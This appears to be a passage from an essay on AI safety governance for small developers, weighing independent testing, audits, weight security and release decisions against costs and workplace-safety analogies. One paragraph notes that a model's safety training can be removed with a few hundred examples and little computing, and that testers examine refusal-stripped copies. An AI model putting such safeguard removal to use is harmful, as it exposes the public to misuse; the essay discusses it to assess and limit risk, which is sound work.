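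Anonymous reporting is impossible in a firm this small. If an employee reports that someone stopped a test early, and only the two engineers saw the test, the founders know that one of them complained. If an outside reviewer speaks privately with every employee each quarter, taking part does not identify anyone as a complainant. The reviewer could then ask for the test log as part of an ordinary review, without mentioning the complaint.

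These conversations might take 16 hours a year, reviewing two releases another 16, and a one-day audit by someone else 8. At €150 an hour, the 40 hours would cost €6,000. A firm of five can therefore afford the three independent verdicts, but they protect staff less well than they would at a larger firm.

### A small firm near the frontier

The twelve researchers with a rich backer who train a large general model have plenty of money but few people. Their errors could also do far more harm, so three of the conditional verdicts become stricter:

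- Outside specialists should test for severe misuse before every major release. Four evaluations at €24,000 each would cost less than 1% of a $14 million training run.
- Someone with no research job should control access to the weights, because the researchers could not recover a stolen copy.
- If the researchers plan to publish the weights, they should need an outsider's approval, since a ten-day delay may be too short to settle a serious doubt.

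A yearly audit would also be too slow, so the company should add reviews after major releases and serious incidents, as Brundage and colleagues advise. Their proposal covers developers less than a year behind the best models, but only part of it applies to open-weight models.

*Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a fully open multilingual model, describes a procedure better suited to open weights. The developers evaluate every release candidate by hand, and a single severe and likely risk can block the release. They also give independent testers early access, including to copies modified to remove the model's tendency to refuse requests. These copies show what the model could do for someone who removed its safeguards. This threat is realistic because research reviewed in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) found that a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars of computing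 can be enough to remove a model's safety training.

### Limits of the comparison with workplace safety

Several of these verdicts draw on research about workshops and building sites, which differ from AI developers in four important ways.

Workplace accidents mostly injure people inside the firm, who have a personal reason to complain, but staff at an AI developer may never meet the people their model harms. This makes it harder to justify letting an owner hold nearly every safety role, as German law does for workplace safety, and strengthens the case for independent challenge and audit. A channel for staff concerns will also miss more problems, so the company needs a way for users and outside researchers to report faults too.

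This objection applies less to the conclusion about audit, because the best evidence for that conclusion comes from factories in Gujarat whose smoke also harmed people with no connection to them.

The harm an AI developer can do grows with use. A five-person firm could have a million users, whereas an accident at a joinery with eight workers can injure only those workers and perhaps a visitor. Small size is therefore a poor reason to relax any of the verdicts. Heavy use does reveal common faults quickly, which supports letting one person both build and test when the errors at stake are minor and frequent, provided someone reads the logs. It doesn't support combining those roles when the risk is a rare catastrophe.

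A developer can't recall model weights once it has published them. In 2024, Microsoft researchers released the model WizardLM 2, then deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. People had already copied it and posted it elsewhere, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that hosting sites can struggle to find and remove models that break their rules, so they offer little protection.

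With open weights, an outsider who finds an error after release can warn people but can't undo the release. That undermines the reason for letting one person both build and test a model, and makes it more important to challenge the work before release. But independence might not have prevented Microsoft's mistake. Android Authority reported that the team said it was unfamiliar with a new release process. Software that blocked the release until the test was complete would probably have prevented the mistake.

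Finally, people understand workplace hazards much better than the hazards of AI. A German owner can learn the main dangers of an office in nine hours, but no course of that length could prepare someone to find every danger in a new model. This strengthens the conclusion about challenge, because a person with different assumptions is more useful when nobody has a complete list of the dangers. It somewhat weakens the conclusion about audit, because auditors need standards to judge a company against, and AI has few well-tested ones.

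### Should under-staffed firms build high-risk models?

One objection to these verdicts is that requiring independence would shut out small developers. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) assumed that complying with an earlier draft of the EU's rules would take five full-time staff three months per general-purpose model, and estimated the total cost at 0.07% to 1.34% of the capital needed to build a cutting-edge model. That is about 2,125 hours of work, or 4% of a year's working time for a firm of 30 and 25% for a firm of five. Compliance could therefore ruin a small company that fine-tunes models, even if the cost is trivial for a leading laboratory.

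Losing small developers would also harm the public, since large companies may neglect less profitable needs, such as a model that writes good Icelandic. Small developers may also find it harder to get outside help. Reuel and colleagues found that outside evaluators concentrate on American and Chinese models, and warned that new reporting duties could fall hardest on smaller developers and on organisations in poorer countries.

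This objection is convincing against requiring a different person for each of the nine functions. It is weaker against making three of them independent, which would cost the firm of five about €6,000 a year. Gipiškis and colleagues also point out that small providers can choose how to limit risk. One might restrict who can use its model, while another might publish the weights but limit the model's dangerous abilities. A firm that chooses a safer product needs less oversight.

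The opposite objection is that a firm that can't staff these functions should not build high-risk models. An airline that can't arrange an independent audit is not allowed to fly, however small it is. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of AI safety for young people, warns that safeguards fail when the people responsible lack the authority, money or capacity to act, and argues that not deploying a system should count as a legitimate safety measure.

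People could apply this principle in different ways, but whether a firm can get a competent, independent check before it does something it can't undo is a better test than a minimum headcount. Several large developers also lack a risk officer or internal auditors, and a team of twelve careful researchers with good outside testers may be safer than a company of a thousand that ignores its own testers. A firm also may not know that its model is high-risk until it has tested it.

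By that test, the objection is right about the few models that could cause severe and permanent harm. The EU Code makes an exception for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator, which would be too lenient for the two people who fine-tune a model on virology papers if they wanted to publish the weights. If they can't find or afford a virologist to test the model, they should not release it. A virologist's test might later show that they can safely offer it to a few known laboratories from their own servers, where they could still withdraw it.
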